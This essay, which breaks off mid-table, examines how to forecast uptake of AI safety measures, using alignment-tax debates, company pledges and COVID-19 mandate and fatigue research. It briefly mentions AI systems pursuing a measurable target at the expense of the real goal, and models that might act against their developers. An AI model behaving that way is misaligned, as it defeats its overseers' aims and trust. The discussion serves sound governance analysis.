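# Forecasting Compliance with AI Safety Rules by Developers, Deployers and Users

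## What a compliance forecast is and what AI governance plans assume

A compliance forecast estimates how many of the people or organisations that a safety measure applies to will follow it, and for how long. Health officials need such forecasts for vaccines, and security engineers need them for software updates. In AI governance, the field concerned with how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, the question is whether companies, workplaces and ordinary users would adopt safety measures that are cheap and ready to use. Many AI governance plans assume they would and focus on developing the measures.

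Compliance means doing what a rule or a promise requires, whether or not anyone enforces it. Uptake is the share of potential adopters of a measure who adopt it. A company that promises very little can comply perfectly while uptake of the protective measure across its industry stays low. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, and a mandate is a legal or institutional requirement that carries a penalty or the loss of some access. Voluntary safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes its plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results, became standard among leading AI companies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now also impose legal duties of disclosure and documentation, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

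Developers, deployers and users face different compliance decisions. A developer is a company that builds an AI model, and it decides, among other things, how firmly to commit to safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's framework listed "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without explicitly committing to them. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to work. If it builds on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, it has to decide whether to add its own filter for harmful inputs and outputs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, reported that most models companies rent out online come with some filtering, and that the lack of standard tools makes adding it elsewhere slower and more expensive. A user is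 a person who works with the model directly. For example, a programmer with an AI coding assistant chooses whether to restrict what the assistant can access or change, and whether to review its changes one by one or approve them in bulk.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers usually discuss such choices in terms of an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax could range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to all of the system's performance, where the only options are an unsafe system or none. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, places the likely tax between these extremes.

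Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after ChatGPT's release. The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does on a task than an unaligned one. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions, this tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing its base model, GPT-3. The third part is the delay from alignment training, which took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse its data and code.

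Christiano distinguished two strategies for dealing with the alignment tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, one is to get the tax paid, by persuading individual companies or by helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax through research until the extra cost is, in LessWrong's wording, "low enough that the developers would be willing to pay it". That wording contains a prediction that developers will adopt a safety measure once research has lowered its cost, because it treats cost as the obstacle to adoption.

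There is decent evidence for half of this. Leike argued that alignment taxes hinder adoption, and that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too. Where alignment improves the product, the market encourages it. On average, human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But this evidence shows only that a large tax can block adoption or that a benefit to the buyer can drive it. Most safety measures fall between the two, placing a small burden on someone who gets little benefit in return.

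A LessWrong post from August 2022, *What if we solve AI Safety but no one cares*, listed reasons why companies might ignore a finished solution. They might think powerful AI is far off, misunderstand the method, fear losing ground to competitors, or want to try out a new idea. Of these reasons, only the fear of competitors is about cost. One reader was more hopeful, arguing that a real solution would also fix everyday faults in which AI systems pursue a measurable target at the expense of the goal it stands for. Another expected companies to adopt a cheap solution as one more item on a product checklist, in a version that might end up the opposite of the original.

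### Cheap measures and costly ones

Some researchers think companies will accept little beyond undemanding safety measures. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined a company in a hurry that pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who take seriously the possibility that its models will act against it. Those ten can install only measures that need little computing power (he pictured 3% of the company's total) and ask almost nothing of colleagues, who would otherwise have the measures removed. He called this outcome "scarily plausible". His colleague Ryan Greenblatt discussed a much more demanding measure in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025). A high-assurance safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on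 the scale of human extinction. Greenblatt suggested that the bar might be a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

Several readers thought even Shlegeris's modest picture was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone's workflow untouched, with the likely exception of checking the company's internal AI use after the fact. Another doubted that a careless company would give 3% of its computing power to a subject it did not care about. If they are right, a measure that costs little money can still try other people's patience, and a forecaster who looks only at the budget will overestimate its uptake.

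How much this matters depends on how much the low-effort measures leave undone. Greenblatt thinks they leave quite a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

One reply to the pessimists is that costly safety measures need not apply everywhere. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposed reserving expensive, heavily vetted AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Companies already control their bank accounts this way, giving a few trusted employees access and making everyone else file a request. If the safe agent costs 100 times as much and handles 0.1% of the work, the total bill rises by about 10%.

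The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how much of the work needs the robust agent. Using the same agent for 1% of the work, the top of Gooen's range, roughly doubles the bill, and Leike thought a 10% increase might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Someone also has to decide which tasks are dangerous, and they save money on every task they classify as safe. Gooen expects buyers to choose robust agents for their most important work by default. That seems right for work that is important to the buyer, but it is less obvious for work whose failure would mostly hurt other people. Gooen also concedes that risk might be spread across too many tasks for anyone to concentrate protection on a few.

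Shlegeris has since narrowed his claim. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he wrote that the burden a safety measure places on a developer predicts adoption well when the developer shares the concern but is short of time, or when concerned staff bargain with management and choose which concessions to ask for. It predicts adoption much less well when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or badly informed employees. The company then does whatever satisfies those people, and it may matter more whether a request is easy to understand and verify than how burdensome it is. He now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies towards larger sacrifices. A forecaster therefore needs to know who is asking for a measure before using its burden to predict adoption.

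### Five steps between a measure and its effect

Medicine met this problem earlier, with clinical guidelines that doctors had every reason to follow and often did not. A model named after the researcher Pathman splits the path into awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence. As *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* defines the terms, adoption is the clinician's intention to use a practice and adherence is its observed use. AI measures need a slightly different list, because many of the relevant actors fall outside any rule to begin with:

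1. The rule or measure covers the actor.
2. The actor knows of it.
3. The actor adopts it.
4. The actor uses it properly.
5. The actor keeps using it.

A forecast needs a rate for each step among those who got through the step before. Multiplying the five rates gives the share of all relevant actors for whom the measure works:

P(covered) × P(knows, if covered) × P(adopts, if knows) × P(uses properly, if adopted) × P(keeps using, if used properly)

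With a 90% rate at each of the five steps, 59% of actors end up protected, and with 80% the figure is 33%. Multiplying only the last four rates gives lasting compliance among the actors the rule reaches, which can be high even when the rule doesn't reach a large group.

Firms can misjudge whether a rule covers them. Those unsure whether the EU's AI Act applies to them can consult online compliance checkers, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) warns that a wrong answer can carry through into a firm's documentation, safeguards and release decisions. Researchers can also mistake a rule that doesn't apply for one that was broken. *Beyond the threshold* points out that if a doctor looks up a guideline and correctly concludes that it does not fit the patient, a study that counts only visible adherence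 will record a failure.

*Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, a survey of Indonesian primary care doctors, found that high awareness of a guideline did not always lead to adoption or adherence. It also matters which of these steps a published number describes. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents said they regularly used one guideline, while a systematic review cited in the article put adherence to guidelines at 35%. The two figures cover different guidelines and were measured differently, so the gap does not show how much doctors exaggerate. But it does show that a forecast could be far off if it used a self-reported rate as the rate of proper use.

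The last step, continuing to comply, is easy to forget. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* opens with a saying of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz about the gap between thinking and doing, which ends "what is done is not always done again". Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Safety tax functions* (2024) for treating the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability. If it does vary, a measure that was easy to adopt for this year's AI model may be burdensome for next year's, and a company that adopted it willingly can drop it while caring about safety as much as before.

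### Harms that shrink with uptake and harms that one actor can cause

How much a given rate of compliance reduces harm depends on the type of harm. Some harms fall roughly in proportion to uptake. If careless use of coding assistants leaves security holes in software, each programmer who starts reviewing the assistant's changes removes some of the holes, and raising uptake from 40% to 70% halves the share of programmers who don't review them. For harms like this, a forecast error of a few percentage points is tolerable.

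Other harms need only one non-complier. Suppose ten developers could each build a model capable of catastrophe, and each has a 95% chance of following the necessary precautions. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 99% each, it is still nearly 10%. Companies watch one another, so their choices are probably not independent. For the same average rate, this makes it less likely that only one fails to comply and more likely that many do. Either way, the forecast should be of the least careful actor's behaviour, not the average. Shlegeris thinks it very likely that, if many companies deploy powerful AI at once, at least some will be careless.

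Open-weight models raise the number of relevant actors far above ten. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor such models. *Position* (2026), on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, observes that safety efforts usually target industry providers, while hobbyists who build on those providers' models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to keep the original safeguards intact. If one hobbyist removes the safeguards and shares the result, everyone who downloads it gets a model without them. Near-perfect compliance among large companies would not prevent this, because the failure happens at the first of the five steps.

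### Plans that lean on voluntary uptake

Company pledges, the most prominent plans of this kind, assume that companies will keep their promises even when doing so becomes expensive and nobody can punish them for stopping. They also assume that the companies that sign are the ones that matter. The record so far is uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies from 13.3% to 83.3% on one set of pledges. Safety frameworks have a related weakness, since none of the providers in the 2025 evaluation of frameworks offered proof that its safeguards against misuse would be strong enough for its own risk thresholds.

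Voluntary codes and standards are open to a much wider set of organisations, and they rest on the assumption that documented controls work. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7 countries, has a framework for organisations to report how they manage AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 participants. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. These volunteers were presumably more willing than most organisations, so a forecaster should expect a lower rate of proper use if the same code spread to everyone else.

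Governance plans that rely on user tools, such as permission settings and content filters, assume that people will use them once they are available. Coding assistants are a fair test of this assumption because the protective habits take almost no effort. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, found that some participants restricted the assistant's permissions or asked it about remaining security problems once the code worked. These habits were effective, but less experienced participants mostly had none. The study suggests building them into the tools and into training. If a protective setting is on by default, a forecaster only has to estimate how many people will switch it off, not how many will find it.

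## COVID-19 vaccination: hesitancy, mandates and backlash

By the summer of 2021, almost any adult in a rich country could quickly get a free COVID-19 vaccine that greatly reduced the risk of severe illness. Low cost and availability were not enough to ensure near-universal uptake. Lewandowsky, Schmid and colleagues (2023) reported in *Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* that uptake of the first course in Europe ranged from 21.1% in Kyrgyzstan to 92.6% in Spain by June 2023, despite adequate supply. In some US surveys, uptake was more than 30 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

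Hesitancy means delaying or refusing an available measure. Lewandowsky and colleagues group its causes into seven types. People may distrust the vaccine or the authorities behind it, think the disease is mild, face practical or psychological hurdles, weigh their personal risks and benefits, feel little duty to protect others, reject social monitoring, or believe conspiracy theories. Only the hurdles and some of the personal risks and benefits resemble the costs included in an alignment tax.

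### Survey answers and later uptake

Vaccination is unusually useful to forecasters because pollsters asked people about their intentions in advance and governments then counted the doses. Zintel, Flock and colleagues (2022), in *Gender differences in the intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19*, reviewed 60 surveys from February to November 2020, when the public could not yet get a vaccine. In one UK survey of more than 32,000 people in the autumn of 2020, 64% intended to get vaccinated. A year later, more than 78.5% of people had received a first dose.

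Zintel and colleagues note that uptake was in most cases higher than the early surveys had indicated. Usually people do less than they say they will, as when they plan to exercise and don't. A forecaster who had lowered the British survey figures to allow for this intention-behaviour gap would have underestimated uptake even more.

The review proposes several reasons for the surprise but does not test them against one another. Some people who had said no changed their minds, and information campaigns and a convenient rollout may have removed the obstacles they had in mind. Infections and deaths rose, while millions of people had the vaccine and were fine. Very high uptake among the groups at greatest risk made vaccination look normal. Governments also began restoring some freedoms to vaccinated people.

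How analysts read the answers probably contributed too. Many of the surveys offered a "not sure" option, and the review's main calculation counted those answers as refusals. That is reasonable for comparing groups, but using the share of firm yeses to forecast uptake assumes that every undecided person will refuse.

The surveys also had mixed success in predicting which groups would be less likely to get vaccinated. Across the 46 studies with usable data, covering 141,550 people, men's odds of intending to get vaccinated were 41% higher than women's. Men did end up with a higher vaccination rate in Germany, by 79% to 73% in one survey, but in the UK women's rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than men's.

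A survey taken closer to the decision predicted uptake much better. In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Germans in May 2021, when only priority groups could get a dose. They found that 73% either had both doses already or agreed to voluntary vaccination. By late July, when supply no longer limited uptake, 73% of German adults had had at least one dose. Growth in the number of vaccinated people then slowed from 1.37% a day to 0.16% a day, as one would expect if most willing people had already been vaccinated. An exact match in one country owes something to luck, but the German respondents were also asked about a vaccine that existed and that they could soon get, whereas the British respondents had been asked about a hypothetical one.

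Schmelz and Bowles also surveyed 2,018 of the same people three times, in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021. On average, 16.9% opposed voluntary vaccination in any one survey, but only 3.3% opposed it in all three. A third of those strongly opposed in autumn 2020 had a dose or an appointment by May 2021. Someone looking at each survey separately could easily have mistaken a changing group of opponents for a fixed one. American polls found 12 to 16% of people "definitely" against vaccination from December 2020 to January 2022. The people in that group may also have changed, but the polls did not track individuals.

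Careless answering could in principle produce the same pattern. Schmelz and Bowles checked this by assuming that nobody had changed their mind and that all the changes in answers came from random replies. In that case, about 32% of answers would have to be random, and the true share of steady opponents would be 5.9%, which is still small.

Demographic characteristics such as age, gender and education accounted for less than 1% of the difference between steady opponents of voluntary vaccination and everyone else. Adding beliefs, such as trust in public institutions and in the vaccine's effectiveness, raised the share to 15%. For steady opponents of compulsory vaccination, adding beliefs raised it from 3% to 48%. Beliefs are harder to observe than demographics, and they change, so forecasts based on them need updating.

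### What certificates and mandates did

From the spring of 2021, several governments went beyond persuasion. Many required people to show a certificate, usually of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, to enter places such as restaurants, stadiums and museums. These certificates count as mandates here, though mild ones, because people without one could not enter.

Canada's ten provinces announced their schemes on different dates between 5 August and 21 September 2021, which created something close to an experiment. *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in weekly first doses in provinces that had announced a scheme with the change over the same weeks in provinces that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything affecting the whole country. Announcements raised weekly first doses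 by 66% on average, and the increase began within two weeks. Estimates for single provinces ranged from 34% in Ontario to more than 300% in Alberta, although Alberta was also giving out $100 debit cards for part of that time.

The 66% surge was from a low base, because on average 83.3% of eligible Canadians had already had a first dose when their province made its announcement. By the end of October, the schemes had raised first-dose coverage by between 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points. Karaivanov and colleagues found no significant effect on second doses.

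Mills and Rüttenauer studied six countries that introduced certificates between April and August 2021. *covid certificates* describes their synthetic control model, which combines data from 19 countries without certificates to estimate how vaccination would have gone in each of the six without them. Vaccinations rose from about 20 days before the rules took effect until about 40 days after. According to the University of Oxford, where Mills works, uptake rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, which had started with below-average coverage. There was no significant effect in Germany, where coverage was already high, or in Denmark, where vaccines were in short supply. People under 30 responded most. Where the rules covered only nightclubs and large events, the biggest increases were among people under 20.

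*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes* estimated the gains in France, Germany and Italy up to the end of 2021, also by comparison with a modelled alternative. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023) reviewed mandates, certificates and cash incentives in *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* and converted the results of Mills and Rüttenauer into percentage changes. The table compares the estimates.

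| Country | Change in daily doses, Mills and Rüttenauer (from Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung) | Added first-dose coverage by 31 October 2021, Karaivanov and colleagues | Added first-dose coverage by end of 2021, *The effect of COVID certificates* |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | +41% | 8.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Italy | +14% | 12.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Germany | +11% (not significant) | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |
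| Israel | +25% | | |
| Switzerland | +27% | | |
| Denmark | +11% (not significant) | | |
| Canada | | 2.4 to 3.0 points | |

The studies all find that certificates increased vaccination, but they differ on how much. Karaivanov and colleagues estimate a much larger effect in Italy than in France, while the other two studies find a larger effect in France. Some of this difference comes from the studies' different end dates and populations, and some from the difficulty of estimating what uptake would have been without certificates. In Germany, the gain measured to the end of 2021 became statistically significant only in late November, when the government extended certificates to workplaces. A forecaster could reasonably expect certificates to raise uptake by 5 to 13 percentage points in a country where around 60% of people already have a first dose, and by much less where more than 80% do.

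Small payments did little to raise vaccination among the people certificates were aimed at. Karaivanov and colleagues cite a randomised trial in a Californian county that offered unvaccinated members of a health plan $10 or $50. Neither sum raised vaccination, nor did health messages or a tool for booking appointments. In a Swedish trial, about $24 raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points, but the participants were not yet eligible for a vaccine, so many were just waiting their turn. People who have had months to accept a vaccine and have not done so are harder to persuade.

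Employers could apply more pressure by requiring vaccination. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung cite a study of American health workers in which uptake of at least one dose was 23.5% higher, in relative terms, where employers did so, and more even across social groups. The study did not assign mandates at random, and hospitals with willing staff may have found it easier to impose one, so the true effect could be smaller. Italy went further in April 2021 and suspended health workers without pay if they refused vaccination (Odone, Dallagiacoma and Vigezzi, 2022, *Vaccine Mandates in the COVID-19 Era*).

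Austria was the only European country to make vaccination compulsory for all adults, according to *An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance*, and its law provided for fines of €600 to €3,600. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, which covered eight countries, associated the mandate with a continuing fall in daily doses, of 332 per million people per day. It associated Italy's mandates, which barred unvaccinated people in the affected groups from their workplaces, with a delayed or temporary rise in doses.

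Austria's fall could be a backlash, but the evidence is weak. The eight-country study did not account for changes in how many doses people needed, and people who have declined vaccination for months are the hardest to persuade with a general mandate. Austria later suspended the law, so the effect of years of enforcement is unknown. Odone and colleagues note that governments eventually lifted most such mandates.

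### A model in which enforcement lowers willingness

The case against mandates is at its most precise in a model that Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, published before most governments had acted. It assumes that willingness depends on how many others have had the vaccine and on whether they had a choice. Call the share of the population already vaccinated *f*, and the share who would rather be vaccinated than not *p(f)*. The model runs in rounds:

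1. At the start of a round, everyone knows *f* and knows whether vaccination is voluntary or compulsory.
2. These two facts determine *p(f)*. It rises with *f*, because people copy others and because others' good experience reassures them. Schmelz and Bowles call this conformism.
3. Everyone who wants the vaccine and has not had it gets it, so the next round's *f* is whichever is larger, *f* or *p(f)*.
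4. The process stops when *p(f)* no longer exceeds *f*, since nobody willing is left.

Compulsion lowers the willingness curve, because some people who would choose the vaccine object to being made to have it. It also flattens the curve, because a neighbour's vaccination is less persuasive if she may have had no choice.

Small reductions in people's willingness to be vaccinated can compound when people copy one another. In a hypothetical example with linear effects, 30% of people would accept a voluntary vaccine before anyone else had it, and each further 10 points of coverage would persuade another 6% of the population. Coverage would rise from 30% to 48%, 59% and 65%, and level off at 75%. If compulsion cut the initial share to 25% and the share persuaded by each 10 points of coverage to 5%, willing uptake would level off at 50%, 25 points lower.

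Schmelz and Bowles use S-shaped curves instead, like those that economists have found for the spread of hybrid corn and colour televisions. The first few people vaccinated persuade hardly anyone else, rising uptake in the middle of the campaign persuades many, and the last holdouts barely respond. With such a curve, willing uptake can stall at a low level even though a much higher level would also sustain itself, with a tipping point between the two. A government using compulsion would have to vaccinate people against their wishes until coverage passed that point. After that, more people would again be willing than had been vaccinated, and uptake would rise without further compulsion.

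In this model, a mandate is necessary if voluntary uptake would stall below the target, but it wastes effort and goodwill if uptake would pass the target without it. A government cannot use the model to determine which situation it is in, and Schmelz and Bowles say that their curves are hypothetical, not estimated.

The model is based on a survey of 2,653 Germans, who were questioned in the spring and again in the autumn of 2020. About two-thirds agreed to voluntary vaccination both times. The share who fully agreed to vaccination under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Of those who mostly or fully agreed to compulsory vaccination in the spring, 40% no longer did by the autumn, while 18% of the others had come to agree. People who stopped agreeing were concentrated among those whose trust in public institutions had dropped, but average trust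 stayed high, so it cannot explain the overall fall.

Schmelz and Bowles offer three explanations for the lower willingness. The first is reactance, the resistance people feel when a rule seems to take away their freedom to choose. The second is that compulsion turns a moral choice into a matter of obedience. Consistent with this, people who described themselves as more willing to help others were more likely to support voluntary vaccination but not compulsory vaccination. The third is that people may take a mandate as a sign that the authorities don't expect them to want the vaccine or don't trust them to do their part.

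This evidence is far from a forecast of compliance, because the survey asked people how much they agreed with getting vaccinated under a mandate, not whether they would obey one. Schmelz and Bowles chose the wording on purpose, and they presume that most Germans would say they'd comply with the law. The fall from 44% to 28% is therefore a fall in consent. A mandate can lower consent and still raise the number of people vaccinated, which is roughly what the panel and the certificate studies suggest together.

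The panel's third survey also suggests that the damage from a mandate depends on its timing. Schmelz and Bowles used it to estimate that a mandate in late July 2021, when most willing people had been vaccinated, would hardly have changed attitudes overall. About half of the undecided would have stayed undecided, and slightly more would have become opposed than willing. Of the 13.7% who were opposed, 2.8 percentage points would have become willing.

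Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, by contrast, advise governments to act early, before people's attitudes settle and the subject becomes political, because certificates raised uptake most where coverage was low. But when coverage is low, many people would still come forward without a mandate. In early 2021 demand exceeded supply, so a mandate would have added little and could have reduced goodwill. Three-quarters of the Germans who opposed compulsory vaccination in every survey had agreed to voluntary vaccination at least once. The caution of Schmelz and Bowles is therefore the better guide to the first months of a rollout. Which approach is better after that remains an open question, because nobody has compared an early mandate with an early voluntary campaign under ample supply.

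### Reactance and other behaviour

A mandate might also achieve its aim but do harm elsewhere, if people who resent it refuse other things that are still voluntary. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in Germany and the United States. Only 1,572 of its 4,629 participants took part in one of its two experiments. These were 993 of the 4,050 people who answered its four German surveys, and 579 Americans. In the surveys, German support for a COVID-19 vaccine mandate fell from 73% in April 2020, during lockdown, to 41% in late October.

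In the German experiment, conducted in June 2020, each participant imagined either a voluntary or a compulsory vaccination policy. Some also read why high vaccination rates help public health or the economy. Participants then rated how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed they felt and how much the policy restricted their freedom, on scales from 1 to 7. Average reactance was 3.44 under the mandate and 2.54 under the voluntary policy.

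That modest difference combined two strong and opposite reactions. Among people who disliked mandates, a mandate raised reactance by 4.29 points, or by 3.53 if they had read the reasons for it. Among people who favoured mandates, the voluntary policy caused more reactance, by 1.46 points without the reasons and 2.13 with them.

The reactions carried over to flu vaccination, which remained voluntary in the scenario. Through reactance, the mandate lowered opponents' intention to get a flu shot by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.70 points if they had read the reasons for the mandate. It raised supporters' intention by 0.29 points, or by 0.42 points if they had read the reasons. The net effect in a real population would depend on how many people were on each side and how strongly they felt.

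In the American experiment, run in November 2020, the mandate applied either to every adult or only to health workers. Participants showed more reactance when the mandate covered them, but those it did not cover showed some too. For each extra point of reactance, the stated likelihood of getting a flu shot fell by 0.52 points and that of wearing a mask in shops by 0.12. More reactant people were also more willing to sign petitions, join lawsuits and look for ways to avoid the vaccine.

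Sprengholz and colleagues controlled which policy people were assigned, but not how angry they were. People who are quick to resent a mandate may already think less of flu shots and masks, and some of the association must come from that. All of the outcomes were intentions in an imagined situation, and the researchers expected real reactions to be stronger. For the mandated vaccine itself, however, *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a literature review, found more consistently positive results in studies of uptake than in studies of intention.

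Germany's measles mandate allows a test with a real policy and actual vaccinations. From March 2020, children in preschool childcare or school needed proof of immunity, and parents faced fines of up to €2,500. Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2022), in *How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities*, surveyed 4,863 parents about six months later. About 74% thought the vaccine should be compulsory for children in kindergarten or school, and 14% showed clear reactance.

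Among parents of babies, each one-point rise on the five-point reactance scale was associated with half the odds that the child had received the combined vaccine against six other diseases, including whooping cough and polio. After adjustment for the parents' general views on vaccination, the odds were still 27% lower. The adjustment makes it much less likely that the reactance scale simply measured dislike of vaccines, but doesn't rule it out, because the survey questioned each parent only once and had no measure of their views before the law.

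The first official national data for 2020, however, showed no fall in infants' coverage for other vaccines, including diphtheria and meningococcus C. If even a third of the 14% of parents who were reactant had skipped a vaccine their child would otherwise have had, coverage would have dropped by nearly five percentage points, which the data should have shown. Neufeind and colleagues suggest that the mandate may also have brought other parents to a paediatrician, who could offer the remaining vaccines at the same visit. These early figures predate the end of the transition period for enforcing the law and come from a year disrupted by the pandemic.

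The survey also found that parents with less education and lower incomes knew less about the mandate and the vaccine. A penalty can fall on people who have not heard of the rule. In the five-step account of compliance, these people drop out at the second step, before resentment can affect whether they comply.

Confidence in childhood vaccines fell during the pandemic in 52 of the 55 countries that UNICEF polled. Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute this to hesitancy spreading from COVID-19 vaccines to childhood vaccines, much of it driven by disinformation. The decline occurred in countries with very different policies, so it is weak evidence against mandates in particular. People can also accept a rule they resent. When France extended its compulsory childhood vaccinations, more than two-thirds of respondents in a survey cited by *Mandatory vaccination* agreed with the change, but around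 57% called the law authoritarian.

On present evidence, the direct gain outweighs the spillover. The gain appears in counted doses, in several countries and under different statistical methods, while the evidence for spillover comes mostly from stated intentions and from correlations among a minority. The one official data series that could have confirmed the spillover didn't. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung also find little sign that the policies backfired across whole populations, though certificates and mandates did little to sway the strongly hesitant. Comparing the gain with the spillover now is somewhat unfair to the critics, however, because a surge in doses shows up within weeks, whereas a loss of trust might show up years later, when a government needs cooperation on something else. Researchers are still measuring what happened when governments removed their mandates. *Impact of vaccine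 mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia* is the plan for one such study.

### What applies to people but not to companies

Several of these findings are about individual psychology, and a forecaster should not transfer them to AI developers or other firms. A company's managers may feel the anger of reactance, the moral satisfaction that compulsion can spoil, or the comfort of doing what their neighbours do, but the company itself does not. A firm that dislikes a rule can sue, lobby or move the affected work elsewhere. Whether it does so depends on money, law and its leadership, which vaccine surveys do not measure.

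The Schmelz and Bowles model might still describe companies if something else made *p(f)* rise with *f*. For example, a developer might be more willing to adopt a safety measure once its rivals had, because the measure would no longer put it at a disadvantage. But forecasters would then need evidence about competition to estimate the curve's shape. The second assumption, that compulsion lowers willingness, might even reverse, because a firm that fears being undercut could prefer a rule that binds everyone.

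The psychological findings apply more directly to people who use AI at work or at home. An employee who resents a compulsory approval step may well become careless about optional precautions, much as the German opponents of mandates said they would skip a flu shot. The vaccine studies don't measure how often this happens with software. The certificate results suggest that more users would adopt a precaution if it were tied to something they already want, such as access to a popular tool, and that the response would be strongest among people who were indifferent rather than opposed.

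Even for individuals, vaccination is an easier case than most AI safety measures. A nurse gives the injection, so anyone who turns up almost certainly gets the protection, and the record is nearly always accurate. By contrast, an employee who has to check an AI system's work can click "approve" without reading it. Vaccination also requires very few acts, yet by October 2022, while 68% of Americans had completed the first course, only 34% had received at least one additional dose.

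## Pandemic rules over two years: does adherence wear out?

A vaccination takes a few minutes, but people had to follow the other pandemic rules, such as staying at home and wearing a mask, every day. In March 2020 some of the British government's advisers doubted that the public would keep this up. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned on 9 March that if restrictions began too early, "people will understandably get fatigued". Three days later Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said that people told to stay at home too soon would be fed up when it mattered most. Italy locked down on 9 March and most of western Europe soon followed, but Britain waited until 23 March.

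In *Behavioral Fatigue*, Harvey (2020) tried to trace the idea that people tire of following restrictions, but could not find its source. The 13 March minutes of SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, state that people find quarantine harder the longer it lasts, and that "the evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." SAGE had no comparable evidence for social distancing. An unnamed official attributed the idea to Whitty's experience of patients who did not finish their prescriptions. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence, but the government produced none.

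According to Tanner (2025), in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, Britain's official inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the fatigue theory. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, points out that SAGE recommended a lockdown only days before it happened, so the theory probably delayed serious discussion of the option. Hallett (2025), in the inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, criticised a lack of accountability for advice on behavioural fatigue. According to RNA News' *Chief medical officer for England and chief UK medical adviser*, Vallance told the inquiry that Whitty regretted the remark.

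### What the measurements found

Policy fatigue is a decline in adherence over the life of a rule that isn't due to changes in the rule or the risk. Weariness is only one possible cause. The main epidemic models of 2020 assumed that adherence would stay constant, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Flagging vs rising adherence*.

The largest test is *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021). It used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, in which people rated on a five-point scale how often they had taken various precautions in the past week. It also used mobile-phone location data from 124 countries. For each country, it compared later behaviour with behaviour in the first 30 days after the first compulsory measure, adjusting for how strict the rules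 were at each point. The table shows the changes from that first month.

| Behaviour | Change after 150–180 days | Change in the last period measured |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
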